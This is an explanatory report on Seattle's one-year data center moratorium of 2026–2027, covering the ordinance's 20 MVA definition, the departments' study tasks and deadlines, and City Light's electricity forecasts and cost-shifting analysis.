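# Seattle's one-year study of how large data centers affect the city (2026–2027)

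## The pause Seattle adopted in June 2026

In June 2026 the city of Seattle stopped taking applications to build large data centers and ordered its departments to study how they would affect the city's electricity supply, water, land, jobs and public health. Ordinance 127447 set the halt, known in planning law as a moratorium, at 365 days. A two-page work plan attached to the ordinance assigns the studies. Different departments must submit separate reports and draft laws to the City Council, each with its own due date, and the Council intends to base permanent rules on them.

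### Data centers and the demand from AI

A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses computers along with the cooling, network connections, batteries and backup generators that keep them running. Data centers vary widely in size. Eric McConaughey, a Council staff analyst, told councilmembers that one might fill a floor of a downtown office building or a warehouse in eastern Washington. Seattle already has about 30, all fairly small. Some are co-location facilities, which rent space for computers to many organizations, including 911 call centers, hospitals and universities.

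Early in the year, state lawmakers considered a bill whose findings state that data centers "are growing larger to support artificial intelligence" (Washington State Legislature, *Second Substitute House Bill 2515*, 2026). The language models behind chatbots run on very large numbers of chips working together, and every chip draws power and gives off heat that the building must remove. The Seattle City Council's *Councilmembers introducing moratorium on data centers in Seattle* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centers used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world's consumption. Their use had been growing 12 percent a year for five years. GeekWire reported that the agency also expects data centers to drive roughly half of the growth in US energy demand by 2030.

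Land in Seattle is expensive, and data center developers have usually built where land and electricity are cheap, often well away from cities. But many of those places have run out of spare power, and access to electricity has become the main bottleneck, according to Kim in *Five large data centers eyed for Seattle*, a Seattle Times report of April 10, 2026. Seattle owns its electric utility, Seattle City Light, whose dams on the Skagit and Pend Oreille rivers often generate more power than the city needs. In recent dry years they have sometimes generated too little, and City Light has had to buy power on the wholesale market.

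### Megawatts and megavolt-amperes

The Seattle documents often use megawatts and megawatt-hours. A megawatt (MW) is one million watts and measures how fast a building uses energy at a given moment. Megawatt-hours measure the amount of energy used over time, so a data center drawing 20 MW around the clock uses 480 megawatt-hours a day.

A megavolt-ampere (MVA) measures electrical capacity, which is voltage multiplied by current. On the grid, voltage and current both swing back and forth 60 times a second. If they swing exactly in step, each megavolt-ampere delivers one megawatt of usable power. If they are out of step, part of the current flows without doing any work, and the usable power is lower:

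usable power (MW) = capacity (MVA) × power factor

The power factor is a number between 0 and 1. At a power factor of 0.95, a 20 MVA connection delivers 19 MW. Engineers rate transformers in MVA because the equipment has to carry all the current, whether or not it does useful work. For most purposes, a reader can treat 20 MVA as a little under 20 MW.

Comparisons with homes are much less reliable than figures in megawatts. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, equated 20 MVA with the demand of around 16,000 homes, or 800 homes per MVA. Seattle City Light's *Getting Ahead of Data Center Power Demands* (2026) equates 10 MVA with about 2,000 homes, or 200 per MVA. The two probably use different measures of demand. KIRO 7's figure works out to 1.25 kilowatts per home, a plausible average over a year, while the utility's works out to 5 kilowatts, closer to what a home might draw at a busy hour.

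### From the April reports to the June vote

Seattle adopted the pause after a state bill on large data centers failed in March 2026. House Bill 2515 would have required the centers to cover their own grid costs, cut their power use when supplies ran short and publish sustainability reports. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that a state working group was not expected to produce a new bill until 2027.

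On April 10, a newspaper reported that four companies had approached City Light about five large data centers with a combined maximum demand of 369 MW, roughly a third of what the city uses on an average day. The utility had signed nondisclosure agreements and would not name the companies or the sites. According to Gizmodo, Mayor Katie Wilson told the Guardian that she first heard about the projects from the newspaper story. About a week later GeekWire, citing local radio, named three of the companies as Prologis, Equinix and Sabey. The projects were then in preliminary engineering, and nobody had formally applied for electric service.

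Three activist groups (350 Seattle, Troublemakers and the local chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America) organized an email campaign against the projects. The mayor responded on April 18 in *Statement on data centers* (Wilson, 2026). She wrote that the city had not authorized or permitted any new data centers and that her staff were looking at long-term policies, "including exploring a moratorium on siting new centers".

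Councilmembers Eddie Lin and Debora Juarez and Council President Joy Hollingsworth announced on April 30 that they would introduce a moratorium. Two developers had already pulled out by then, according to Government Technology's *Data Center Developers Pull Seattle Plans Amid Opposition*. *Seattle Advances Data Center Moratorium, Amid Public Backlash* (Sundberg, 2026) reported that the remaining developers, Equinix and Prologis, were still considering two sites in SoDo, an industrial district south of downtown, and one in Tukwila, a separate city that also buys its power from City Light.

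The formal steps went quickly. The legislative history in the Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 127447* (2026) runs as follows:

| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| May 19 | Lin and Hollingsworth introduce the bill |
| June 3 | The land use committee recommends an amended version, 5–0 |
| June 9 | The full Council passes it, 9–0 |
| June 11 | Mayor Wilson signs it |

The mayor signed the bill two months and a day after the first newspaper report. The Council acted this quickly by passing it as an emergency ordinance, which needs a three-quarters vote (seven of the nine members) and takes effect as soon as the mayor approves it. The Council also exempted the moratorium from the environmental review that Washington's State Environmental Policy Act normally requires, reasoning that a full review would take too long.

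GeekWire reported that more than 50 people testified on the day of the vote and none spoke in favor of data centers. Councilmembers said they had received more than 98,000 emails. These numbers measure how well the opponents had organized and are a poor guide to what the whole city thinks. But a national Gallup poll from March, which Sundberg cites, also found that seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers for AI in their own communities.

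By the spring, before Seattle adopted its pause, more than 54 local moratoriums were in place, according to a count by the research group Good Jobs First that Davis Wright Tremaine cited. Many were short freezes while officials rewrote zoning rules.

### What the ordinance halts

While the moratorium lasts, Seattle cannot accept, process or approve applications for large data centers. The moratorium covers new construction, expansions and conversions of existing buildings in every zone of the city. It applies whether a data center stands alone or serves another main use on the same site. Facilities already operating may still apply to add up to 20 MVA. The Council did not settle what happens to a project that a developer had filed days before the vote.

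What counts as a data center depends on a definition that the Council wrote into the municipal code through the City of Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (2026), which is the formal title of Ordinance 127447. A facility has to meet all three parts:

1. Its primary use is housing, operating or co-locating computer and networking equipment and handling, storing, processing and backing up digital data.
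2. Its capacity is more than 20 MVA.
3. It generally needs uninterruptible power supplies and the infrastructure that goes with them, such as cooling, backup power and battery storage.

The descriptions of use and equipment fit nearly every data center, so in practice the capacity figure determines which facilities the legal definition covers. Most of the 30 or so small facilities already in Seattle fall outside it, even though people call them data centers.

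The definition does not specify how to measure "capacity", which could mean the service City Light agrees to supply or the rating of the equipment in the building. The state bill was more precise. Under the version in the Washington State Legislature's *SB 6171 Senate Bill Report*, a facility counted if its maximum contract demand, the power it had signed up for, was 20 MW or more, and neighboring properties under common ownership counted as one facility. Seattle's definition has no equivalent rule for a developer who splits a project across adjoining lots. The Council did direct the Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections (SDCI), which reviews permits, to require every land use applicant to state the project's electrical capacity in MVA. The department needs this figure to tell which applications to refuse.

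No part of the test concerns AI. The ordinance mentions "artificial intelligence" once, in a finding about the city's technology economy. The moratorium would cover a 25 MVA center that stored only hospital records but not a 15 MVA center full of AI chips. What Juarez told a cheering audience on June 9 could suggest otherwise: "This is Seattle's position on AI and data centers." Her written statement in the Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* is closer to the law. She wrote that the moratorium "does not stop AI or data centers".

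Critics have objected that the city is punishing ordinary infrastructure for problems caused by AI. The Seattle Times' *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), an opinion piece from August, argues that data centers long predate the AI boom and that hospital records, 911 dispatch and payroll depend on them. That is true, but the objection has less force against this ordinance, because the facilities doing that work in Seattle today are small and can keep operating and even grow. It would matter more if someone proposed a large general-purpose center, which the city would have to turn away along with the AI ones. There is also a decent argument for ignoring what a data center is used for, since the strain on a substation depends on how much power the building draws.

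At the May 20 meeting of the Seattle City Council's *Land Use and Sustainability Committee* (2026), Lin, the committee's chair, gave the fullest explanation on record for the threshold of 20 megavolt-amperes. He said the sponsors had largely taken the 20 MW figure from that year's state bill. They wanted a standard that Seattle could share with the state and neighboring cities, since joint work would be difficult if every government defined large data centers differently. They also wanted to leave room for smaller facilities that support essential services, such as the city's 911 center. Lin attributed the switch from megawatts to megavolt-amperes to "our research" but gave no details.

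Lin acknowledged that the sponsors had needed a number quickly. He said it was not "the permanent definition" and that he expected the final rules to distinguish several kinds of facility.

In July 2026 the city adopted a separate City Light policy that charges higher electric rates to data centers requesting new or expanded service of 10 MVA or more, a lower threshold than the moratorium's. A new 15 MVA center can therefore still apply for a building site in Seattle, but it will pay more for electricity. The moratorium applies only within the city limits, while City Light's rates apply across its whole service area, which includes parts of Tukwila, Burien, Renton and several other places. The moratorium never covered the Tukwila project, one of the three remaining in late May.

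### Why a study comes with the pause

In the ordinance's findings, the City of Seattle declared that it needed time to work out how to update its regulations, and that fees and measures to limit harm should be in place before anyone files for a permit. Hollingsworth described the pause as "doing our homework". When the sponsors first announced the moratorium in April, they paired it with a resolution requesting impact studies. The Council also passed that measure, Resolution 32204, on June 9.

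State law is another reason. Washington cities get their power to impose a moratorium from RCW 36.70A.390, which lets a council adopt one before holding a public hearing. MRSC's *Development Regulations and Zoning*, a guide for local governments, explains that the council must then hold the hearing within 60 days of adoption. The statute caps a moratorium at six months, but allows up to one year "if a work plan is developed for related studies". A council can renew a moratorium for six months at a time, and each renewal requires another hearing and new findings of fact.

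One section of Seattle's ordinance schedules the hearing, and the next approves the work plan under RCW 36.70A.390. The moratorium runs for 365 days, the longest first term the statute permits. Without a work plan, it would have expired around December 11, 2026 unless the Council renewed it, before SDCI's zoning proposal is due in January 2027. The study is therefore both a policy choice and a legal condition for pausing for a full year.

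The condition is fairly light, however. It requires a plan that provides for the longer period, but its wording does not make the second six months depend on the departments finishing their studies, on time or at all. A late report would be a political problem for the Council and would leave less time to write good rules before June 2027, but as the statute is written, it would not by itself end the moratorium.

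## What the city must study, who does it, and by when

Three documents set out what the city must study: the work plan, Resolution 32204 and a list of steps that Mayor Wilson published on May 1, 2026. They overlap a good deal, but they differ in legal force and in the size of facility they cover. The work plan sets the due dates for the studies.

### Tasks and deadlines

The plan opens with an order. The Council "directs" four departments, and any others with a part to play, to analyze the impacts listed in the ordinance and to send back reports and any necessary legislation on schedule. The four are City Light, SDCI, Seattle Public Utilities (SPU), which runs the city's water, sewer and waste services, and the Office of Sustainability and Environment (OSE). The City of Seattle divided the work as follows:

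| Task | Lead | Due | Required product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use and costs | City Light | July 1, 2026 | Analysis, proposed policies, rate structures and any necessary legislation |
| Water use and costs | SPU | October 30, 2026 | The same, for water |
| Zoning and development standards | SDCI | January 2027 | Analysis and proposed legislation, for Council action by March 2027 |
| Community benefits | OSE, with a team from several departments | February 1, 2027 | A framework of voluntary commitments and possible permit requirements |
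| Economic impacts | None named | None | The analysis that the mayor called for on May 1 |

City Light and SPU must both propose rates and policies that keep data centers from raising utility costs for the people and businesses the two utilities serve, inside or outside Seattle. They should also consider best practices, including cooling with non-potable (undrinkable) water. The Council thus assumed that data centers might raise other people's bills and asked how to prevent it, rather than whether it would happen.

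City Light's deadline fell 20 days after the mayor signed the ordinance, while SPU had about 20 weeks. City Light could realistically meet its deadline only because it had started well before the vote. On May 1 the mayor's office said the utility was finalizing its policy on large loads, customers whose demand is big enough to require new supply or equipment. The agendas in Seattle Channel's *2026/2027 Parks and City Light Committee* (2026) show councilmembers taking up a bill on City Light's new rates on June 17, July 1 and July 15.

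SDCI has the longest list of instructions. It should consider rules that keep data centers apart, and its proposal should include design and green building standards. It should also distinguish large data centers from small, medium and shared ones, taking into account data centers that already exist or hold permits "in Seattle and the surrounding region". That region includes Tukwila, where one industrial park holds 18 data centers, most of them co-location facilities, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Inside One of 18 Data Centers Operating in Tukwila Industrial Park* (2026).

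The city's own count is unclear. In the ordinance, the Council found that "several" smaller data centers exist in Seattle, all of them downtown. In its April 30 announcement, it put the number at about 30, "located across the city". SDCI will need a better inventory before it can say how far apart new ones should be.

OSE's assignment is the community benefits framework, a set of standards and contributions that the city may ask of developers. The standards would cover noise, heat, air and water pollution, labor conditions, and public reporting of energy use, water use and emissions. The contributions could include money for affordable housing, daycare, tree planting or district energy, which heats several buildings from a shared source. Some of these could become conditions of a land use permit where the city has legal authority, and the rest would be voluntary.

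SDCI's draft law is due in January, before OSE's framework on February 1. This order is awkward because parts of the framework may belong in the law. The Council would then have at most two months to fit them together before its March target. If it missed that target, it would still have some time before the moratorium ends in June 2027.

Critics of the moratorium had asked for several of the same measures. The opinion piece in The Seattle Times argued that each of the Council's concerns already had a suitable tool, and its list of full-cost electric rates, water standards, and rules on siting and noise covers most of what the departments are to draft. The piece objected to the halt because the city could have commissioned the studies "without halting a single application". That is true logistically, but Washington law often lets a developer who files early enough have a project judged under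 the older rules, a protection called vesting. Without a pause, the companies whose plans prompted the study might have filed before it produced any rules.

### What the Council ordered and what it requested

An ordinance is a local law, while a resolution is usually a formal statement of what a council thinks or intends. Resolution 32204 is worded as such a statement. Its full title, given in tldrgov's *Parks and City Light Committee* (2026), a summary of the June 3 committee agenda, describes the Council as "requesting engagement and cooperation from the Executive", meaning the mayor and the departments under her. The Seattle City Council used a stronger verb in its June 9 press release, writing that the resolution "directs" departments and the Mayor's Office to analyze the impacts, but the title is the better guide to the resolution's legal force.

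The title names six kinds of impact:

- the grid's capacity and reliability
- water use
- what the utilities charge
- land use and development
- employment and the wider economy
- public health

When the sponsors described their draft in April, the list had eight entries. Two of them, environmental sustainability and community well-being, are missing from both the title and the June press release. The omission matters little for the environment, because the Council named it in the ordinance's findings and included it in OSE's task.

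An amendment from Councilmember Bob Kettle, which passed unanimously on June 9, added to the study how government, healthcare and education rely on existing data centers, GeekWire reported. Kettle said one downtown data center heats about half a dozen nearby buildings and supports the city's first responders. The amendment also specified that AI is driving demand for very large, or "hyperscale", facilities. It pushes the study to look at what the city would lose if its rules were too broad, a question the work plan barely covers.

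On May 20 and June 3, Lin's land use committee considered the ordinance in the morning, and Juarez's Parks and City Light Committee considered the resolution in the afternoon. At the May 20 morning meeting, Hollingsworth said the two measures worked together. She wanted departments to find out whether data centers offer any public benefit, such as heating and cooling for other buildings or investment in infrastructure. Councilmember Alexis Mercedes Rinck said that many of her questions from an earlier meeting were still unanswered, but that she accepted this because the Council was moving quickly.

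The work plan opens with an order that covers all the reports and their timelines, but the wording of the individual tasks varies in strength. City Light and SPU "should" transmit their analyses and SDCI "should" determine appropriate standards, while OSE "shall" lead its team. Lawyers normally read "shall" as a duty and "should" as advice. The most natural reading of the plan is that every department must analyze the impacts and report on time, with some freedom over the details.

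If a report is late or lacks detail, the Council cannot simply discipline the department head responsible, because Seattle's department heads answer to the mayor. It can call officials to a hearing, withhold money in the budget or write the rules itself.

### The mayor's four steps

Because the mayor runs the departments, her statement carries practical weight even though it is not law. The Seattle Mayor's Office's *Mayor Wilson identifies initial steps for action on data centers* (2026) sets out four steps:

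1. City Light finishes its large-load policy, so that residents do not bear the cost of extra equipment and power purchases.
2. City Light and SPU survey best practices around the country and propose rates and legislation "in the next several months".
3. The city lobbies for a state law on large data centers in the 2027 legislative session.
4. The city prepares a report on the economic impacts of data centers.

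For the second step, the Council gave the two utilities assignments with due dates. It was much less specific about the economic report the mayor had called for, writing in the work plan's introduction that departments "should coordinate City efforts" on it. Neither the mayor nor the Council set a due date for the report or put a department in charge of it.

The report is to consider where data centers would most likely go if Seattle permanently banned or restricted them. This is the only task in the three documents that expressly concerns the consequences of refusing data centers. If a ban moved them to Tukwila, they would still draw on City Light's system. If they went to another utility's territory, City Light's customers would avoid the strain, and Seattle would lose whatever jobs and tax revenue came with them. The Council would presumably want this analysis before its planned March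 vote.

The same step covers how data centers might fit into the city's emergency management policies. The Council did not mention emergency management in the ordinance, so this part of the work is based only on the mayor's instruction.

Her third step has progressed the most outside City Hall. Sundberg (2026) reported in *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* that Governor Bob Ferguson and two state legislators announced a push for data center regulation on November 30. They had not finished the bill, but the policies under discussion resemble those in House Bill 2515, which failed in March. These policies include cost protection for other electricity customers, higher standards for water use and a ban on nondisclosure agreements between developers and public agencies. SDCI's proposal has to align with state law, and the 2027 session runs from January into late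 April, so the Council could vote on zoning rules in March and state lawmakers could override them in April.

The mayor and the Council also described different sizes of facility. The mayor wrote of data centers drawing 10 MW or more, while the ordinance defines a data center as one above 20 MVA. The draft resolution, as the Council described it in April, defined data centers by their equipment, with no minimum size. The work plan calls for comparing large facilities with small and medium ones, so at least SDCI has to study some below the ordinance's threshold. A 15 MVA center is within the range the mayor described but outside the moratorium, and each department may have to decide for itself how closely to study centers of that size.

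### Impacts without a lead department

Electricity rates, water rates and zoning each have one department and one date. Several other impacts that the Council named do not.

The resolution's title lists grid capacity and reliability first, but City Light's task in the work plan is about what customers pay. The utility can hardly estimate the cost of new equipment without checking the grid's spare capacity, but it could complete the task as worded by proposing rates and saying little about the risk of outages.

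The work plan splits the study of jobs between two tasks. OSE's team is to consider labor standards and requirements for onsite workers, which the city could set as terms for a developer. The economic report, which has no due date, is to estimate how many people a data center would employ and consider how else the land might have been used. The Council did not name Seattle's Office of Economic Development in the work plan.

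Responsibility for public health is even more divided. OSE is to consider pollution limits, monitoring and restrictions on fossil fuels for backup generators, while SDCI is to propose building standards that reduce environmental impacts. These measures could protect people's health, but nobody is specifically assigned to estimate how much illness a data center of a given size would cause. The work plan lists the Puget Sound Clean Air Agency, the regional air pollution regulator, among the bodies that departments should consult, but it does not name Public Health – Seattle & King County, the local health department.

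Kettle's subject, how hospitals, schools and government depend on existing data centers, also has no lead. The closest assigned task is for SDCI to treat small and shared facilities differently from large ones. The department could do that by size alone, without asking hospitals what they would do if their data centers could not expand.

The city must still study every impact named in the ordinance, despite the gaps in the plan, because the Council's opening order covers them all. But the gaps make it easier for several reports to mention a subject briefly without any of them analyzing it properly. Bauer (2026), in *How Can Local Governments Prepare for Data Centers?*, advised Washington's local governments to combine planning for land use, economic development and utilities in "a cohesive approach". OSE leads Seattle's only formal team across departments, and that team's product is due last.

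Bauer also recommended planning for a data center's closure, for example by requiring a year's notice and a fund to prepare the site for another use. The work plan has no task on closure or on how much data center capacity the city needs. A speaker at the July 15 public hearing wanted residents to help decide how much is needed, according to KIRO 7's *‘Ban data centers entirely’* (2026).

### Staff and money

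The ordinance provides no money or new positions, and the work plan does not mention consultants. Departments have to do the work with existing staff or seek more through the regular city budget. The Seattle City Council's legislative record lists a fiscal note for the bill, in which city staff normally estimate a bill's costs.

The departments are funded differently. Customers' bills pay for most of what City Light and SPU do, so customers will largely fund the utility studies. SDCI relies on permit fees and on the General Fund, which is mostly tax revenue and pays for ordinary city services. The City of Seattle's *2026 Adopted Budget* explains that SDCI must show that its fees recover no more than the cost of the related services. That rule may limit how much zoning research it can charge to permit applicants.

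Permit fees are likely to rise anyway. Mayor Wilson's proposed budget for 2027 and 2028 would raise building and land use permit fees in general by 10.7 percent, The Registry reported.

### Departments that study and draft

Every department with a deadline must analyze a problem and propose a remedy together. This saves time and involves people who know what an inspector can check or a billing system can handle. But the Council will receive the evidence from officials who already have a proposal to defend. For example, a department that has settled on a spacing rule has little reason to emphasize data suggesting that spacing does not matter.

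The sponsors' views add some pressure to the study. Juarez said on June 9 that she would stop AI and data center development entirely if she could. Lin had written in April that he wanted rules to "prohibit mega data centers" unless they met economic and environmental conditions. On the other side, Joe Nguyen, who heads the Seattle Metropolitan Chamber of Commerce, told Axios (2026) that he feared the city's policies would be "more symbolic than they are functional". Detailed cost and siting studies would address his concern well, provided that departments report findings against a ban as readily as findings for one.

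City Light has a more specific conflict of interest. It must tell the Council what data centers would cost everyone else, but it earns revenue from the customers it connects, and it had signed nondisclosure agreements with data center developers before the public knew of their plans. Public ownership reduces the conflict, because City Light has no shareholders and the Council approves its rates. An outside analyst would also have to rely on the utility for most of the data about its substations and power contracts. That is a reason to have someone else check the calculations, since few people outside City Light could otherwise spot a mistake.

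The City Light Review Panel, a group of customer representatives, advises the city on the utility's strategic plan and rates. According to the panel's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for June 17, its chair, Leo Lam, planned to represent it that afternoon at a Council committee meeting whose agenda included the strategic plan and the new rates. The panel could serve as a check on the departments' work, but the Council gave it no role in the data center work plan. The plan also requires no outside review of the departments' own figures, although under the standards OSE is to consider, developers would have to disclose emissions, energy and water figures verified by a third party.

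Consultation could provide some of that scrutiny. The Council said departments should consult labor unions, building trades, environmental and energy groups, consumer advocates, neighborhood groups, tribes and affected companies. The *Resolution on Data Centers and AI* from MLK Labor, the county's labor council, had urged the mayor and Council to convene a stakeholder process with worker organizations as "central participants". But the consultation list appears only under OSE's task. City Light, SPU and SDCI can consult the same groups about rates and zoning, but their assignments don't require it.

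## Electricity: load forecasts and cost calculations

City Light had the first deadline. It had to estimate how much power a large data center would draw from a system whose spare capacity is already shrinking, and work out how to keep other customers from paying for that power.

### How 369 MW compares with the city's use

The 369 MW that Kim reported for the five proposed data centers is about a third of the city's average use. City Light's dams and power contracts supplied 9.85 million megawatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 1,120 MW, according to Seattle City Light's *2026 Integrated Resource Plan* (2026). But 369 MW is the data centers' maximum, and a data center seldom draws its full contracted power all year. If the five averaged 75 percent of their maximum, an illustrative figure, they would use about 277 MW, or a quarter of the city's current average use.

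Reliability depends more on demand in the busiest hour than on average demand. Seattle's demand peaks at about 2,000 MW on cold winter days, according to Seattle City Light's *Future State and Our Customers*. At full power, the five projects would draw the equivalent of about 18 percent of that peak.

City Light also gave a lower total in FOX 13 Seattle's *Who pays for AI?*, saying several companies had explored sites that could need up to 317 MW altogether, with individual projects of 54 to 120 MW. The 52 MW gap is about the size of the smallest project, so the two totals may count different numbers of sites, but this is a guess.

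Both totals are out of date because two developers withdrew in April. If each of the five projects fell within City Light's range of 54 to 120 MW, the remaining three would need between about 160 and 260 MW. These figures are based on developers' inquiries, not on commitments to build.

### Forecast growth and dry winters

Washington requires larger utilities to publish a long-range plan for their power supply, known as an integrated resource plan. City Light's 2026 edition runs to 2045. To prepare it, the utility's planners simulated their existing dams and contracts under 870 combinations of weather and river conditions. The usual industry standard allows a shortfall on no more than one day in ten years. With nothing added, City Light's current supply would miss that standard by 2030, and by a wide margin later:

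| Year simulated | Days with a shortfall, per ten years |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 2 |
| 2035 | 20 |
| 2040 | 53 |
| 2045 | 207 |

These are not predictions of blackouts, since City Light does intend to add supply. They measure how much it has to add.

The greatest risk to the power supply is a cold snap of several days during a dry winter. Heating raises demand while river flows are low, and cold snaps tend to bring little wind or sun. About 77 percent of City Light's power is hydroelectric. Roughly half of that comes from its own dams, and it buys most of the rest from the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells power from dams across the Northwest. From October 2028, a new contract will give City Light a share of what Bonneville's dams can produce, which will make its supply more flexible but more dependent on each year's water.

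Drought already costs customers money. City Light keeps a reserve, the Rate Stabilization Account, to absorb swings in power costs. In 2023, dry conditions and high wholesale prices emptied it so quickly that the utility had to move in $60 million of operating cash. Without the transfers, the account would have fallen to negative $30 million, according to Seattle City Light's *City Light Review Panel Meeting* (2026), a packet for the panel's May 4 session.

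The planners want to add 1,002 MW of wind, 600 MW of solar and 109 MW of batteries by 2035. These are nameplate figures, meaning output under ideal conditions, so comparing them directly with City Light's 2,000 MW peak would overstate their contribution. A wind farm produces far less than its nameplate figure on average, and sometimes nothing during the hours City Light most needs power.

The plan is a poor guide to data centers' electricity demand. Its demand forecast dates from November 2024 and includes what City Light called "a realistic amount of data center growth". According to a footnote in the appendices, published as Seattle City Light's *The 2026 Integrated Resource Plan* (2026), the forecast leaves out the recent rise in data centers' requests for service, so it may be too low for data centers. It may also be too high for electric vehicles, because it predates the repeal of federal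 tax credits for them.

City Light finished a newer forecast in December 2025. In *Load Forecast and DSMPA Key Assumptions*, Diaz Duran and Hamilton (2026) told an advisory panel that the forecast includes new data center loads, which partly offset slower growth in electric vehicles. They also called data center demand highly uncertain, and the two withdrawals and the moratorium that came after the forecast have supported that view.

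In the draft strategic plan that went to the Review Panel in May, Seattle City Light expected average demand to rise about 13 percent and the winter peak 19 percent. The draft gives inconsistent dates for the 13 percent rise, by 2035 in one passage and over the next six years in another. Nineteen percent of a 2,000 MW peak is 380 MW, so the five data centers at full power would have added about as much to the peak as City Light expected from growth in demand from all its customers. Some of that expected growth is from data centers, so the two amounts may partly overlap.

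City Light could not count on the wholesale market to cover the difference. In its resource plan, it assumed it could buy no more than 200 MW in hours when the whole region was short of power, and the five projects' maximum demand is nearly twice that.

City Light has outlined three scenarios for its next resource plan, due in 2028: a baseline, one with faster electrification of buildings and transportation, and one in which supply is expensive and hard to buy. None isolates the effect of data centers. Running the same simulations with an extra 100, 200 or 369 MW of steady demand would give the Council a direct estimate of the risk to reliability.

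### Shortages of power and shortages of wires

Seattle City Light might be unable to serve a large data center in SoDo even in a wet year with full reservoirs, because transmission could limit how much power reaches the site. Much of the power crosses Bonneville's transmission lines, and City Light acknowledges that it cannot serve its customers without them. Its slides on the "future state" of the region's transmission system list a "Fast Execution" timeline of five to six years from start to finish for new lines.

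Closer to the customer, power passes through a substation, where transformers lower its voltage, and then along local cables. Either can reach capacity while the rest of the system still has room. *Strategic Investments for Long-Term Reliability*, which Seattle City Light presented to a Council committee in December 2025, included direct connections for large customers among the required transmission investments. City Light's examples of these customers were data centers, the University of Washington, and CenTrio, a district energy company.

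Different shortages also need different remedies. If City Light is short of energy during a dry season, it can buy more elsewhere or pay customers to conserve. If it is short for a few hours on a cold evening, batteries may be enough, or large customers can cut back. These measures don't add capacity to an overloaded transformer in SoDo, so the utility has to build new equipment there, which takes time even when the customer pays.

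An integrated resource plan deals mainly with power supply and the long-distance lines that carry it. It cannot show whether a given substation has spare capacity, so City Light's engineers have to study each site. Two data centers that need the same amount of energy could have very different connection costs. SDCI will need to know those costs before it decides where to allow data centers.

### Counting in homes

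Comparisons of electricity load to household use in Seattle differ by a factor of four. KIRO 7's works out to 1.25 kilowatts per home, and City Light's works out to 5. The Seattle City Council used nearly the same rate as KIRO 7 when it equated 369 MW with about 300,000 homes.

City Light's billing examples help explain the lower figure. In its May packet, a house with electric heating uses 841 kilowatt-hours a month, which averages 1.15 kilowatts over the month's roughly 730 hours. The Council's conversion thus represents the typical home by the average use of an electrically heated house over time.

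The utility gave no basis for the 5 kilowatts, and the figure is too high to be an average home's share of the winter peak. City Light has 467,866 residential meters. At 5 kilowatts each, homes alone would draw 2,339 MW, more than the entire system's peak. The figure could be the peak draw of a single all-electric house, which engineers might use to size equipment. Homes rarely all peak at the same time, so their average share of the system peak is lower.

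The choice of measure changes the comparison enormously:

| Basis for one home | Power per home | Homes equal to 369 MW |
|---|---|---|
| City Light's 10 MVA comparison | 5 kW | 74,000 |
| House with electric heating, average use | 1.15 kW | 320,000 |
| House without electric heating, average use | 0.87 kW | 425,000 |
| Apartment with electric heating, average use | 0.63 kW | 582,000 |

The last figure is larger than City Light's total number of residential meters. All four rows are also based on the assumption that the data centers run at full power constantly.

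City Light uses a third conversion from megawatts to homes for solar farms. The minutes in Seattle City Light's *City Light Review Panel Meeting* (2026), the packet for June 17, equate 87 MW of new solar capacity with 24,000 homes, or 3.6 kilowatts each. This ratio makes sense because solar panels produce nothing at night and little on dark days, so it takes several kilowatts of panels to supply a home that uses one kilowatt on average. Applying the solar conversion to a data center would badly understate how many homes would use the same amount of electricity.

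### How costs shift between customers

Cost shifting happens when one group of customers causes a cost and another group pays part of it. Ordinary pricing can shift costs whenever new power costs more than power from existing sources.

Consider an invented utility, with round numbers that are not City Light's:

1. Existing customers use 9 million megawatt-hours a year. Their power costs $60 per megawatt-hour on average, or $540 million in total.
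2. A data center arrives and uses 1 million megawatt-hours a year, a steady 114 MW.
3. The utility's cheap dams are fully committed, so it buys new power at $100 per megawatt-hour. This adds $100 million, the incremental cost of serving the data center.
4. Total cost is now $640 million for 10 million megawatt-hours, and the new average is $64.

The utility can charge everyone that average, or it can charge the data center what its own power costs:

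| | Everyone pays the average | Data center pays incremental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Price for existing customers, per MWh | $64 | $60 |
| Existing customers pay in total | $576 million | $540 million |
| Price for the data center, per MWh | $64 | $100 |
| Data center pays in total | $64 million | $100 million |

With average pricing, existing customers pay $36 million more a year without using more power. A household using 634 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $2.50 more each month. If the utility builds a substation for one customer and spreads the cost across all customers' rates, the other customers also pay for most of that equipment.

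If new power instead cost $50 per megawatt-hour, the average would fall to $59 and the data center would lower everyone's bills. According to Brattle's *Large Loads Interconnection Tariff Designs and State Actions* (2025), a consulting firm's overview, charging a new customer the existing average benefits other customers when the incremental cost of serving it is below that average, while charging the incremental cost keeps the new customer's costs off their bills. A new customer can also help pay for lines and buildings that the utility would have to maintain anyway.

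Whether data centers raise other people's bills therefore depends on the local system. In slides for the Regulatory Assistance Project, which advises energy regulators, LeBel, Eberle and Griffin identified some conditions under which growth hurts existing customers: expensive power plants run more often, more energy is lost in the lines and reliability suffers. A utility already near capacity should worry about a new data center, but one with spare capacity in its plants and lines could welcome it.

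Seattle looks much more like the stretched one. It built its dams decades ago, and their power is cheap. City Light staff told the Review Panel in November 2025 that new supplies would cost significantly more and that they expected market prices to nearly double. The minutes are in the January 21 packet, Seattle City Light's *City Light Review Panel Meeting* (2026). In April, staff told the panel they did not believe any customers were subsidizing others, apart from those funding the low-income discount, and that it would be unfair to let new large loads benefit from decades of other people's investment in hydropower.

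That fairness argument has a weakness. Every new user adds to the need for expensive power, but City Light does not charge the incremental cost to a family that buys an electric car. One defense of treating data centers differently is that a single company's decision can force the utility to buy a large block of power, while electric cars arrive gradually. The city also wants people to stop burning gasoline and natural gas, which gives it a reason to share the costs of electrification but not those of data centers.

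### The large data center policy

City Light had a policy for large power requests ready months before the public heard about the five projects. The utility showed the Review Panel an early version in June 2025, and by November managers described the policy as complete and were waiting only for a new Council committee. At that point, the policy covered any customer requesting at least 10 MVA of new or additional service, and City Light had identified 13 customers it might affect. Managers expected the most difficulty for large users with big plans to replace fossil fuels, such as the University of Washington, the Port of Seattle and CenTrio.

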